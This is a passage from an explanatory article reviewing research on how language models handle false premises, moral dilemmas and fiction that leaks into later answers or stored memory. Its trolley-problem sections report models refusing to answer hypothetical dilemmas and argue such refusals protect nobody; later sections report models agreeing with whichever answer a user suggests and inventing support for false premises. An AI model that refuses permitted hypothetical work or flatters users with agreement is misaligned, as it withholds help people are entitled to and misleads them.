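| Predicting a program's output, with lists numbered from 1 instead of 0 | 73.5% | 24.8% | 90.9% |
| Judging whether a chess opening is legal, with knights and bishops swapped | 87.8% | 53.6% | 100.0% |
| Deciding whether a conclusion follows, from premises that violate common sense | 98.8% | 82.7% | 97.4% |

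GPT-4 usually registered the change but still did much worse on the task. This alone doesn't show whether it lacked the ability or failed to use it, or that the usual condition had overridden the new one. A wrong sum in base 9 may be the base-10 answer or a carrying error. GPT-4 made both kinds of error when asked to write code that drew objects upside down or on their side. It sometimes left a house or a penguin unturned, which looks like an override. In other cases it turned the object but drew it badly, with cakes and unicorns that were simplified or hard to recognise.

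Some of the changed tasks may also be inherently harder. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that sums in base 9 have more digits on average, and that a musician asked for a note of a melody in an unusual key might first find it in the familiar key and then transpose it. But difficulty can't explain all of the results. GPT-4 did better in bases 8 and 16 (60.2% and 74.0%) than in bases 9 and 11 (38.6% and 56.5%), although 9 and 11 are closer to 10. Bases 8 and 16 are common in computing, so GPT-4 had probably seen many more examples of them.

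Of the four tasks, the logic task comes closest to testing a false factual premise, and accuracy fell least on it. GPT-4 got 80 of 81 problems right with the original premises and 67 after the researchers rewrote them to be false. On the original problems, models were more often right when more of the premises were true. They also did better when the correct label matched the truth of the conclusion, which suggests that they sometimes judged the conclusion without considering the premises.

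### Believable conclusions

Psychologists call this tendency *belief bias* when they find it in people. A believable conclusion makes an argument seem valid. Belief bias is one of several *content effects*, in which the subject matter of a problem changes how well people reason about its logic. In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) gave the same problems to people and to models of the time.

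The easiest problems began with a supposition such as "If puddles are bigger than seas". The participant chose between a continuation that followed from the supposition (seas are smaller than puddles) and one that was true in the real world. People and models both did well, and the researchers found no significant effect of content on accuracy.

Syllogisms, arguments that draw a conclusion from two premises, were harder. For example, many people accept that if all students read and some readers write essays, then some students write essays. This doesn't follow, because the essay writers could all be other people. People are much less likely to accept an argument of the same form that concludes that some students are professors. Lampinen and colleagues found that people and all the models were more accurate when the logically correct answer was also the believable one.

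People and models tended to accept arguments with believable conclusions, whether or not the arguments were valid. They also rejected some valid arguments because the conclusions were unbelievable, but this effect was generally weaker. Only the weaker effect is an override in the sense used here, because stored knowledge displaces what the premises establish. When someone accepts the essay argument, stored knowledge instead fills a gap that the premises leave open. A single figure for content effects combines the two, so it can overstate how often stored knowledge overrides a false premise.

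*How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) cites later studies that found the same bias in multiple-choice syllogisms and in several rules of propositional logic, which deals with words such as "if", "or" and "not". *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a public competition on the problem, with 960 syllogisms split evenly between valid and invalid arguments and between believable and unbelievable conclusions. The organisers divide a system's accuracy by 1 + ln(1 + CE), where CE is the size of its content effect. A CE of 1 cuts the score by about 41%, so a system can't win by being accurate only on the believable half.

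Joishy, Balappanawar and colleagues (2025), in *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond*, measured more directly how well models override stored knowledge. They tested 11 models, including OpenAI's o3-mini and a Llama model trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, on valid arguments with true or false conclusions. The prompts told the models to reason only from the premises and ignore factual correctness. Even so, average accuracy over six datasets was 72% when the conclusion agreed with stored knowledge and 58% when it conflicted, and the gap appeared across all the models.

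The team's own dataset, CounterLogic, tests whether the gap comes from long arguments. It uses nested categories such as Siamese cats, cats and felines, half of them reversed, and inserts extra steps between premise and conclusion. The gap stayed about the same as the arguments grew longer, so the models don't seem to have lost track of the premise. The form of the argument mattered much more. The gap was minimal for a plain "if A then B; A; so B", but exceeded 30 percentage points for some forms with negation, such as "all cats are Siamese or all dogs are poodles; some dogs are not poodles; so all cats are Siamese". This argument is valid, but the model has to reject one false statement to conclude another.

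Joishy and colleagues roughly halved the average gap, to 7 points, by asking the model whether the conclusion was believable and then, in a separate turn, whether it followed. Overall accuracy rose by 4 points, so the gap presumably narrowed because the models did better on false conclusions rather than worse on true ones. The improvement vanished when a single prompt asked for both judgements. The researchers believe that asking separately lets a model keep its knowledge apart from the rules of the task. Their analysis of the written reasoning offers some support, since recalling facts played a smaller part after the extra question, while planning and working out played a larger one.

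### What reasoning models changed

A model that writes out its reasoning will probably draw consequences from a false premise better, because it can state the premise, list the facts it needs and check each fact against the premise. In Lampinen and colleagues' study, people who took longer over a card puzzle about testing a rule also did better.

The cleanest comparison uses one model with its reasoning switched on and off. *CTE-Bench* (2026) tests whether models can predict what software will do after an imagined change to its code. On a small set of changes whose effects appear only after a delay, DeepSeek V4-Flash got 20 of the 37 affected steps right (54.1%) without reasoning and 29 (78.4%) with it. The researchers call this test preliminary and unrepresentative. An imagined code change also differs from a claim that Paris is in Italy, because the model has to follow the change's consequences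 but may have no well-known fact to suppress.

Older models can also benefit from being given a procedure. In *CounterBench* (2025), a set of formal counterfactual questions, GPT-4o answered every basic question correctly when it followed the researchers' structured method. Wu and colleagues raised GPT-4's accuracy in base 9 from 38.6% to 88.4% by putting 16 worked examples in the prompt, though it still scored higher in base 10, at 99.9%.

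The evidence that reasoning training leaves the problem in place is mixed. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) examines models with 3 and 7 billion parameters after reinforcement learning, which companies use to build reasoning models by rewarding good answers. Under rules that contradicted ordinary knowledge, the larger model's accuracy fell from 74.8% to 41.2% and the smaller one's from 64.2% to 36.0%. The paper concludes that the models recite what they have memorised. But these models are small, and we can't tell from the gap after training alone whether training widened or narrowed it.

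The most striking result for large reasoning models is still GPT-5's score of about 50% when the premise contradicted its knowledge. It did well when the premise agreed with its knowledge, and irrelevant premises almost never misled it. GPT-5 may well have failed to suppress what it knows about rain. It may also have taken into account, more often than a weaker model would, that an expanding desert doesn't obviously help a cactus. Having people answer the same questions would show which explanation is closer to the truth. If they also disagreed with the answer key half the time, GPT-5's score would be weak evidence that its knowledge had overridden the premises.

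## Moral dilemmas and thought experiments whose terms models do not accept

A model can understand a premise and still not accept it. Ethical thought experiments are more open to this than sums in base 9, because they often allow only a choice between two bad outcomes. A student who hears about a runaway trolley, for example, may ask why nobody checked its brakes. *Fighting the hypothetical* is an informal name for rejecting or changing the terms of a thought experiment instead of answering under them.

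### Four ways out of one dilemma

Philippa Foot introduced the trolley problem in 1967, and Judith Jarvis Thomson later developed it. *R.U.Psycho?* (2025), a paper on giving psychological tests to language models, uses Thomson's wording, in which you are driving a trolley through a steep-sided valley when you see five workmen on the track ahead. You try to stop, but the brakes fail. You could turn onto a spur to the right, but one workman is on it. None of the six can get off in time. Is it morally permissible to turn the trolley?

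The failed brakes and the trapped workmen are premises, and answering either "yes" or "no" accepts them. The replies in this table, invented for illustration, give neither answer.

| Response | Example |
|---|---|
| Declining to choose | "There is no right answer, and I don't make decisions about human lives." |
| Inventing a third option | "I would sound the horn and derail the trolley before it reached anyone." |
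| Doubting the stated certainties | "The driver can't know that the man on the spur won't get clear." |
| Answering a familiar puzzle instead | "Turn the trolley, because one death is better than five." |

The last reply is a good answer to Thomson's question, but it is wrong if the prompt has changed the case, for example by saying that the five workmen are already dead.

### How often models decline

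Recent models usually choose when researchers press them to. In *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models*, Neuman, Coleman and Shah (2025) gave the trolley problem to eight models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked each model to analyse the case, pressed it for a clear choice if it had not made one, and recorded a refusal only if it still declined. Several models declined at first, but seven eventually endorsed pulling a lever to divert the trolley, and only Mistral Medium 3.1 still declined. In the footbridge version, where the only way to save five people is to push someone off a bridge into the trolley's path, six models opposed pushing, Gemini favoured it, and Mistral again declined.

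Neuman and colleagues interpret Mistral's refusals as keeping to the role of an assistant that doesn't make personal decisions. Consistent with this, Mistral also declined to choose in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a cooperation game in which nobody dies. But when asked which of nine people to leave out of an eight-person lifeboat, it picked an elderly grandmother, which seems at least as personal a decision. Its refusals may simply vary between conversations. The researchers leave repeated tests in fresh conversations to future work, so one refusal among eight models can't be used to estimate how often models decline.

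Larger studies have mostly tried to stop models from declining. For *Pull or Not to Pull?* (2025), Ding, Jiang and colleagues collected 3,780 decisions from 14 models on 27 trolley scenarios. They presented each scenario under ten framings, nine of which told the model to follow an outlook such as utilitarianism or family loyalty. The instructions required an answer "without evasion", each scenario ended with "You must answer", and the researchers turned off safety filters where they could. In the original case every model chose to pull the lever, the option that also received 73% of some 15 million public votes on the same scenario. The models could evidently accept a scenario's terms when told to, but the study could not measure how often they would otherwise have declined.

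Forcing a choice also hides reasonable objections. As the paper prints it, one scenario is little more than "You're a reincarnated being who will live forever. What do you do?" It mentions no lever and nobody in danger, yet nearly all the models answered "Yes" when it would have been better to ask what the question meant.

Ding and colleagues also checked by hand whether each explanation supported the answer. They found that 8% of explanations contradicted the model's choice when the prompt gave no moral guidance, and 14% did when the model had to follow deontology, an ethics of duties and rules. Some of these contradictions may have occurred because the model would have refused to answer if it had been allowed to, but only a comparison with unforced answers could confirm this.

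The newest models tested this way almost always answered. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) compared five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with reasoning mode on and with it off or at its minimum. Each model judged 100 scenarios three times in each mode. The prompt introduced the task as a moral philosophy study and required a yes-or-no style verdict and a confidence rating in a fixed format.

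Of 3,000 attempts, 37 (1.2%) produced no usable answer, which Madur attributes to technical errors and badly formatted output. Even if all 37 had been refusals in the thinking mode, they would have been about 2.5% of that mode's 1,500 attempts. So there is no sign that longer reasoning led these models to reject the terms. Longer reasoning sometimes changed their verdicts, on 1% of scenarios for Claude and Gemini 3 Flash, 6% for GPT-5.5, 8% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 9% for Qwen3.5.

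All five models judged it permissible to divert the trolley in the classic case. In the sample answers, GPT-5.5 and Gemini rated their confidence 5 out of 5, while Claude rated its confidence 3. A confidence rating lets a model express hesitation and still answer, which may be one reason so few attempts failed.

### The wording that brings on a refusal

The best evidence on refusals comes from older OpenAI models. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, began with a prompt from an earlier study that named the trolley problem without describing it, included the question "Should I pull the lever?" and required a yes-or-no answer. He then changed one part of the prompt at a time and ran each version 100 times per model.

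GPT-4o refused the original prompt about the lever 21% of the time and gave no clear answer another 48% of the time. When Himmelreich described the scenario instead of naming it, GPT-4o answered yes every time. When he kept the name but asked "Is it morally permissible to pull the lever?", it answered yes 99% of the time. The reasoning model o3-mini always answered the lever question, but it refused the original prompt about pushing someone off the footbridge 86% of the time. When he described the footbridge scenario instead of naming it, o3-mini never refused, and it endorsed pushing in 71% of its answers.

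Himmelreich concludes that GPT-4o's refusals were safety behaviour triggered by a request for advice, not evidence of a moral stance. The claim about moral stance is convincing, since a moral objection to pulling the lever shouldn't disappear when someone describes the tracks. But a request for advice can't have been enough on its own to trigger the refusals. The version that described the tracks replaced only the opening sentence and still asked "Should I pull the lever?", and GPT-4o answered it every time. It also answered the footbridge question under every wording, with "No" at least 97% of the time. Perhaps GPT-4o refused only when a request for advice came with almost no story and the answer would have recommended an act that kills someone. That would fit its results, but Himmelreich didn't set out to test it.

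The refusal rate can change even when the prompt and model version stay the same. GPT-4o answered yes to the original wording 30% of the time on 5 March 2026 and 14% nine days later. Himmelreich suspects that OpenAI changed the software it runs around the model, such as its safety filters. If he is right, refusal rates depend partly on that software and not only on the model's weights.

Earlier studies are hard to combine into a trend for similar reasons. In *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (2023), only one model refused clear-cut moral questions with any regularity, about 1% of the time, while several refused ambiguous ones more often. *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (2024) reports a refusal rate of 12.1% for GPT-3 and significantly higher rates for newer models of that period. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*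 (2025) reports that many apparent refusals were failures to follow the required format, and that small changes to the prompt could have a fairly large effect on response rates.

It can be hard to tell whether a model has declined, even from its full reply. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026) includes a reply that first denies that there is one "right" answer, then gives a common argument for diverting the trolley. The reply calls diverting justifiable "from a utilitarian perspective" but never chooses whether to do it. The researchers labelled the reply borderline.

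Cases where a model invents an option or doubts the stated facts are even harder to count, because a yes-or-no format has no category for them. Some may be among the 48% of GPT-4o's replies that gave no clear answer. Models seldom avoid choosing when researchers allow it. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) asked who should receive a donated kidney, and one version of the task allowed respondents to flip a coin. Models chose the coin significantly less often than people did.

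### A trolley heading for the dead

A refusal is easy to notice, but a reply that answers the wrong puzzle looks cooperative, so a user may miss the mistake unless they compare the reply closely with the question.

*Misguided Attention* (cpldcpu, 2024) is a collection of well-known puzzles with small changes that make the usual solution wrong or unnecessary. In one, a trolley is rolling towards five dead people, and pulling a lever would divert it towards one living person, killing someone and saving nobody. Only GPT-4o and another GPT-4 model, listed as "gpt-4t", solved it. In another, a farmer with a wolf, a goat and a cabbage wants only to get the goat across a river. He can take it across in the boat, but every model tested gave a complicated solution to the original puzzle.

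cpldcpu suggests that models mistake the altered puzzle for the original because the original is so common in their training data. This is close to what happens when stored knowledge overrides a false factual premise, except that a whole problem comes back with its solution attached. People make similar mistakes. Psychologists call it the Einstellung effect when someone recognises a familiar pattern and applies a learned routine that doesn't suit the case.

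The trolley problem with five dead workmen is a useful test because the words "trolley", "lever" and "five" all suggest the wrong answer, whereas "vegetarians" could suggest the right one in the cat experiment. The scorer has to read the model's explanation as well as its answer, because a model that objects to pulling the lever in the standard problem would also say "no" here, even if it hadn't noticed that the five are dead.

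This collection is informal evidence. Its notes give a line or so to each puzzle, don't record how many times each model tried it, and concern models that companies have long since replaced. In November 2024, cpldcpu wrote that performance had improved consistently, especially with OpenAI's o1, which could correct earlier mistakes as it reasoned. The prompts are also public and may be in newer models' training data, so a newer model that solves the dead-workmen puzzle may have memorised that version too.

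In *Pitfalls of large language models in medical ethics reasoning*, Soffer, Sorin and colleagues (2025) found the same mistake in medicine, using altered versions of lateral-thinking puzzles and familiar medical-ethics cases. According to a passage from the paper quoted by Mind Matters (2025), they ran each question ten times on seven models, and the models often gave the expected answer instead of adapting to the case. Some of o1's answers also showed this mistake.

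In a standard dilemma, parents refuse a blood transfusion that their child needs, and the question is whether doctors may overrule them. If the prompt says that the parents have agreed, there is no conflict, and a model that still argues for overruling them has answered the textbook case instead. This mistake is more worrying than a wrong answer to a trolley problem, because a doctor's description of a real patient may well differ from the textbook in one decisive detail. In a press release from Mount Sinai, the New York hospital system, Soffer said the altered cases had exposed "blind spots that clinicians can't afford".

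Altered puzzles also make the results on standard dilemmas harder to interpret. Madur warns that the models' agreement on classic cases may come from memorising the consensus answer, and Neuman and colleagues raise a similar worry about "well-rehearsed summaries". The seven models that chose to pull the lever may have followed the stated terms, or they may have repeated the usual answer to a problem they recognised from its first line.

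### When resistance is reasonable

A question phrased as a hypothetical may be a real request for advice. A question about a runaway trolley is plainly hypothetical, but someone who asks whether "a doctor" should stop treating "an elderly patient" may be thinking of their own father. The model often cannot distinguish the two. Himmelreich worries that people will defer to moral advice that changes with irrelevant details of wording, and a developer with the same worry could sensibly want a model to be careful with any question that starts with "Should I".

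These cases also assume unrealistic certainty. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (LaCroix, 2022) discusses a self-driving car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 as she walked her bicycle across the street. The car's software had apparently switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a person and another object. A trolley-style question about that crash would start by stipulating that a person was in the road, which the software had failed to establish. In real decisions, it is good to ask how anyone knows that the brakes have failed or that the man can't get out of the way.

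LaCroix mainly objects to using dilemmas as benchmarks, or standard scored tests. Researchers on self-driving cars had compared the choices of algorithms with those of the public in the Moral Machine experiment, which gathered nearly 40 million data points on unavoidable crashes. A high score on such a test shows that a system agrees with the average respondent, which doesn't make its choices right. LaCroix calls this use of dilemmas a category mistake, because a dilemma has no right answer by design.

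He argues that philosophers use dilemmas differently, varying a case until people's intuitions change and then trying to explain the change. Most people would divert the trolley but wouldn't push someone in front of it, although each act trades one life for five. Foot's explanation was that the duty not to harm people usually outweighs the duty to help them. She was writing about abortion, and trolleys let her examine the principle without the strong views people already hold on that topic. The conclusion explains the intuitions of people who respond this way, and someone with different intuitions hasn't made an error.

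This is a good argument against grading a model's "yes" or "no" as ethical or unethical. It is a much weaker argument for refusing to give one, because philosophers can use dilemmas only if people accept the terms. A reader who rejects the terms has not answered the question, even if the objection is sensible. If a respondent imagines that the man on the spur might jump clear but that the man pushed off the bridge could not, the two cases differ in more than how the one person dies, and nobody can tell what made the answers differ.

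Doubting the stated facts often doesn't remove the dilemma. Suppose each workman has an even chance of escaping. On average, 2.5 people die if the driver goes straight on and 0.5 die if he turns. He still has to decide whether he may steer towards someone who would otherwise have been safe. A reply can raise the doubt and still answer the question, for example by saying that turning is permissible (or isn't) on the stated terms, and that a real driver should also sound the horn.

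### Failures of the frame and matters of policy

A model that answers the familiar puzzle instead of the one it was given has failed to keep to a premise, usually without giving any sign of it. No developer would want this.

Inventing a third option is also a frame failure when the terms exclude it. A model that suggests derailing the trolley in Thomson's case has dropped the premise that the driver can only go straight on or turn. The same suggestion is legitimate if the prompt asks what the driver should do without limiting the choices. A model can note that real drivers can't be sure of the outcome and still keep the premise, as long as it then answers on the stated terms. If it bases its answer on the man probably escaping, it has replaced the premise with its own estimate.

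Declining to choose mostly reflects what a developer wants an assistant to do, and training may have much to do with it. GPT-4o often opened with a refusal and then discussed the dilemma at length, so the refusal did not simply come from misreading the terms. A policy of declining may still be a bad one. Refusing to say whether to pull an imaginary lever does not seem to protect anyone, and a student who wanted help with a philosophy essay could reasonably complain.

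Some models that refuse to choose could nevertheless have lost track of the premise. An experimenter can check by asking how many people will die if the driver stays on course, a comprehension check like the ones that tested whether GPT-4 had understood base 9. The model has kept the premise if it answers five, even if it still won't choose, but not if it answers that this depends on whether the workmen hear the trolley coming.

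## Premises that carry over into later turns and later sessions

A model also has to stop applying a premise once the story or supposition ends. For example, a novelist might use a chatbot to plan a book in which Napoleon spares Venice and the Venetian republic lasts until 1870. Later in the same conversation, while writing an afterword about the true history, she might ask when the republic really ended. The correct answer is 1797, and an answer of 1870 would mean the model had carried the novel's premise into a factual claim.

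She would notice that mistake because she made up the date, but she might not notice if she asked for a list of European republics in 1850 and it included Venice.

### How to test for a leak

In a leak test, the experimenter establishes a premise, signals the return to reality, and asks a factual question to which the premise implies a wrong answer. The experimenter also asks the question in a fresh conversation that never mentioned the premise, because models can also make mistakes without a false premise. Suppose a novel's premise implies the wrong answer 1870, and a model gives that answer in 12 of 100 conversations about the novel and in 1 of 100 fresh ones. The leak rate is the difference, 11 percentage points.

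The experimenter should also check, before the exit signal, that the model accepted the premise, since a premise it never accepted can't carry over into later answers. One way to check is to ask who governs Venice in 1850 in the novel.

| Control | Example | How to read the result |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated question | "When was the Great Fire of London?" | If errors rise here too, the long conversation has made the model less accurate in general. |
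| Weaker exit signal | "When did the Venetian republic end?", without "really" | If 1870 appears only here, the model may have assumed that the story was still going on. |
| Longer gap | Twenty turns about recipes before the question | A lower leak rate means that the premise fades. A higher one means that the model loses track of where the date came from. |

Li and colleagues used a strong signal that the supposition had ended, "In reality", but they put it directly after the supposition in a single prompt, so their results don't show what happens over longer gaps.

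Studies of assigned personas give conflicting hints about how a gap between the exit signal and the test question would affect leaks. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) reports that seven models followed a persona less closely as a dialogue went on and tended to drift back to their default behaviour. If story premises fade in the same way, a longer gap should reduce leaks. But in *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026), a persona's marked trait also affected answers on six unrelated items, and the effect persisted at turn 10 on all eight models. Adding a sentence that described the person's other preferences as ordinary reduced the effect on every model, but kept it below the researchers' threshold throughout on only three. With that sentence in the prompt, GPT-5.5 showed no effect at turn 1 and a clear one by turn 5, so a test that asks its question straight after the exit signal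 could miss a later leak. However, both studies kept the persona in force throughout, and the second measured preferences rather than factual claims.

The closest published experiment to a leak test is in *Influence of External Information on Large Language Models Mirrors Social Cognitive Patterns* (2023). It compares how accurately ChatGPT and other models of the time answered questions with and without invented, counterfactual texts in the context. The texts lowered accuracy on all three types of question, but less so on questions less closely related to them, as a leak would. However, accuracy also fell further when the texts came from a more credible source, so the experiment mainly shows that the models treated misinformation as true. It doesn't test whether they stop using a story's premises once the story is over. No published experiment appears to combine a story, an explicit exit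 and all of these controls.

### Unstable answers

Comparing a model's answers with those from a fresh conversation only works if the fresh answers are stable, and in older models they often weren't. In *Assessing Language Models' Worldview for Fiction Generation*, Khatun and Brown (2024) asked nine models about 885 statements, ranging from facts to conspiracy theories, stereotypes and fiction. They worded each question four ways, including "Is this true?", "Is this true in the real world?" and a version in which the user claimed to believe the statement. No model was perfectly consistent, and only zephyr-7b-alpha and GPT-4 Turbo came reasonably close.

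Mistral-7B confirmed that Canadian butter had a different consistency in 2021 when asked simply whether this was true, but denied it when the user claimed to believe it. If an experimenter had first told the model a story in which the butter never changed and then used the second wording, the denial would have looked as if the story's premise had carried over, even though the model gave the same answer without the story.

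These models are long out of date, and the study gives no error rate that we could apply to current ones. It does support the precaution of asking each question several times, in several wordings and without a story, and keeping only the facts on which the answers agree. Sun and colleagues did something similar when they chose which of a model's beliefs to contradict.

Khatun and Brown also had four of the models write short stories in which a given statement was true. The stories based on fictional statements all began in a world like ours, such as one where unicorns did not exist until someone found one deep in the jungle. In some conspiracy stories by another Mistral model, the statement remained one character's private belief. A model that writes such a story has hardly adopted the premise, so a correct answer to a later factual question is weak evidence that it can stop using one.

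### Opinions that move as the context grows

The largest relevant measurements concern opinions. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models the same questions before and after giving them a task that filled the context with text.

In the first group of tasks, two models debated each other or one tried to persuade the other, for up to ten rounds. The topics were 30 moral dilemmas and 30 safety queries, which were requests that one model in the pair had accepted and the other had refused. In the second group, a model read up to 80,000 words of political writing or did its own web research. Before and after, it answered questions from a set of 51 survey items on subjects such as gun control and abortion. The table shows how often models changed their stated position, in per cent.

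| Model | Debate | Persuasion with information | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 72.7 | 13.5 | 1.7 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9 | 27.2 | 18.4 | 10.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44.4 | 37.8 | 12.2 | 10.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 24.4 | 6.7 | 5.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13.0 | 9.5 |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2 | 10.8 |

The models shifted towards the politics of the text they read, and with conservative texts the shift generally grew as they read more. To test whether the models were responding to specific arguments, the researchers masked the sentences closest in meaning to each survey question, but this did not consistently reduce the shift. In a small test on selected texts and topics, Grok 4 still changed its position 90% of the time after reading conservative texts with the 200 closest sentences masked. The researchers think that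 a text's overall framing matters more than what it says about the question, but they acknowledge that their automatic similarity measure may have missed relevant passages.

If Geng and colleagues are right, a long novel might affect answers on subjects it never discusses, and an experimenter who checked only the novel's explicit premises would miss this. But their study doesn't measure leaks in the sense used here. Its questions have no factual answer key, and a model that changes its answer to a moral dilemma after ten rounds of argument hasn't necessarily made a mistake. They also did not test creative writing, and they asked the final questions immediately after the task, so they don't know how long the shifts last.

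### Asking the model directly

Factual knowledge may hold up better than opinions, at least when the user asks about it directly. In an informal forum report, however, a user described prompting Google's Gemini with the false premises that a substance called phlogiston lets things burn, that heavier objects fall faster in a vacuum, and that a circle can have four right-angled corners. Each prompt presented its premise as established science and asked for an academic explanation. Gemini went along with all three and made up technical terms to support them.

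The user then asked Gemini three direct questions. It replied that a circle can't have corners in standard Euclidean geometry and that the paper cited in the prompt didn't exist. It also described its earlier text as compliance with a counterfactual framework.

The follow-up questions were all about the circle, so the report tests only one case. It doesn't show what Gemini would then have said about fire or falling objects. Even three independent trials would show very little, because a model that carried the premise over 30% of the time would still pass all three about a third of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.34). The questions also made it unusually easy to drop the premise, since the first named standard Euclidean geometry and the last offered compliance with a counterfactual framework as one of three possible answers. The report has no fresh conversation for comparison and no repeated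 trials.

Direct questions may also be the easiest for models to answer correctly. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (2026) covers leaks in the opposite direction, into a role, when a character uses facts that only the author should know. Most models correctly said what a character had no access to, but then had the character talk as if they knew it. Prompt format also mattered a great deal. For Gemma-4-31B, changing only the layout raised leakage from 0 to 62 percentage points.

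If premises behave the same way, a model could tell the novelist that the Venetian republic ended in 1797 and still list Venice among the republics of 1850. A leak test should therefore include questions that depend on the premise without mentioning it. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) uses similar follow-up questions after a model has made a false claim.

### Agreement and ambiguity

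A model can also give a false answer after a story by agreeing with the user. If the novelist asks, "So the republic lasted until 1870, right?", the model may answer yes simply because she seems to think so.

To distinguish agreement from knowledge, Khatun and Brown added a fifth wording, in which the user claimed to believe that the statement was false. GPT-3 often agreed both with this user and with one who claimed to believe the same statement was true. For example, it told one user that affirmative action was necessary for equal access to education, and told another that it was not. No story preceded either question, so a premise carried over from fiction can't explain these answers. Du and colleagues also found that the wording of a user's claim affects how often models follow it.

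A leak test can use the same method. The user asks a neutral question in some conversations, suggests 1870 in others, and suggests 1797 in the rest. If the premise has leaked, the model should sometimes answer 1870 even when the question is neutral or the user suggests 1797. A model that merely agrees will follow whichever date the user suggests. In a stricter version, the user would also challenge the answer, since a model that was only going along with the prompt may retract it.

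The model's tendency to agree may explain part of what Geng and colleagues found in debates, where a persistent opponent argued with it. It's a less likely explanation for the shifts after reading, when nobody was arguing with the model.

In other cases, as with the question about Baker Street, it isn't clear whether the story has ended. If the novelist has been discussing her plot and asks, "And what year did the republic end?", either the novel's date or the real one is a reasonable answer. An experimenter should have a separate scoring category for replies that give both dates and say which is the novel's, because they mention the false date without presenting it as true.

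### What happens to a premise in stored memory

Within a single conversation, the words that marked a story as a story are usually still in the context, which probably helps models keep it apart from fact. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether models could distinguish words they had produced from words in the prompt. They always recognised their own words, which were still in view. When they had read the prompt's word correctly, they usually identified its source too, with an estimated accuracy above 90% for every model with a reliable estimate.

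A later session may contain only a short note from an earlier one. *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (Willison, 2024) describes an early version of ChatGPT's memory feature, in which any text ChatGPT sent to a tool called "bio" appeared in the context of future conversations. Fortune (2024) reported a demonstration in which an OpenAI product lead mentioned in separate chats that her daughter Lina was about to turn five, loved jellyfish and liked pink. When she asked for a birthday card in a fourth chat, ChatGPT produced a pink one with jellyfish.

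In April 2025 OpenAI extended ChatGPT's memory feature to draw on all of a user's past chats (Willison, 2025, *I really don't like ChatGPT's new memory dossier*). According to OpenAI's help page, memory does not keep every detail, and ChatGPT determines which information is relevant to a response.

Memory is meant to carry information over, so a leak happens only if something goes wrong in the process. The table traces the novelist's invented history through two hypothetical versions of that process.

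| Step | Fictional status dropped | Fictional status kept |
|---|---|---|
| The system writes a note | "The Venetian republic lasted until 1870." | "In the user's novel, the Venetian republic lasts until 1870." |
| A month later, the user needs a list of Europe's republics in 1850 for a museum leaflet | The system retrieves the note because it mentions a republic. | The system retrieves the note for the same reason. |
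| The model answers | The list includes Venice. | The list leaves Venice out. |

A note could also omit, in a way that is harder to notice, that a premise is fictional or counterfactual. For example, "User is researching the Venetian republic, which ended in 1870" looks like a harmless fact about the user, but it also states the false date as fact.

The prompts that researchers write for memory systems suggest how a fictional premise could be stored without a label marking it as fiction. *Memory-R2* (2026) prompts a model to organise conversations into "distinct, atomic facts". Each fact keeps a tag for the turn it came from, so a system could in principle trace it back to a story. *DimMem* (2026) instructs a model to save only stable facts, episodes and the user's profile. It has no memory type for fiction, though a careful model might save a novel as an episode in the user's life or leave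 out its plot.

The best measurements of how premises lose their tentative or fictional status in memory come from tests with hearsay. *Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026), a paper by an independent researcher, tested two memory products, mem0 and LangMem, on tentative remarks that a colleague called Alice had become an administrator. Both products rewrote the remarks as plain fact every time, while a simpler store that kept the original sentences never did.

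Mem0 and LangMem both stored a correction when someone made it in the same session as the remark. When the correction happened elsewhere, they kept the old claim, and a model that relied on it to control access wrongly approved 69% of requests with mem0 and 75% with LangMem. Before she ends the session, the novelist would therefore do well to say that the plot is invented. Even that might be too late for some products. Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *PersistBench* that an assistant may write its memories after each turn, as ChatGPT can, or at the end of the session, as Claude can. A note written after the first turn won't reflect anything she says later unless the system revises it.

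Models may drop the label from fiction more or less often than they drop it from hearsay. A hedge such as "reportedly" usually sits in the same sentence as the claim, while a novelist may say "in my novel" once and then discuss the plot for an hour, which makes the label easier to lose. But an hour of talk about chapters and characters also gives a model many other signs that the events are invented. The kind of text clearly matters. *FACTWASH* (Kwon, 2026), which presents a tool for catching dropped labels, reports that these errors made up 55% of the bad memories from conversational hearsay but 7% of those from business email. (A later paper by Kwon describes the 55% and 7% as shares of all memories, which would be a much worse result.) None of the tool's seven checks covers fiction, though one catches a dropped "if".

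### Keeping the label

Some systems keep a record that remembered material is fictional. *MOOM* (2025), a memory system for long role-playing dialogues, stores plot developments and character portrayals as parts of a story. Embrace The Red's *How ChatGPT Remembers You* reproduces a ChatGPT user profile with a note that the user had asked ChatGPT to remember facts that were "often fictional".

ChatGPT may also refuse to save a premise. In *ChatGPT Bugs On Saved Memory Feature*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, a fiction writer complains that it wouldn't store details about a character called Daria. ChatGPT's explanation was that OpenAI's rules limited memory to facts about the user, but a chatbot's description of its own rules is poor evidence. If it did refuse, the premise couldn't carry over into later sessions through a saved note, but the writer also lost a useful feature.

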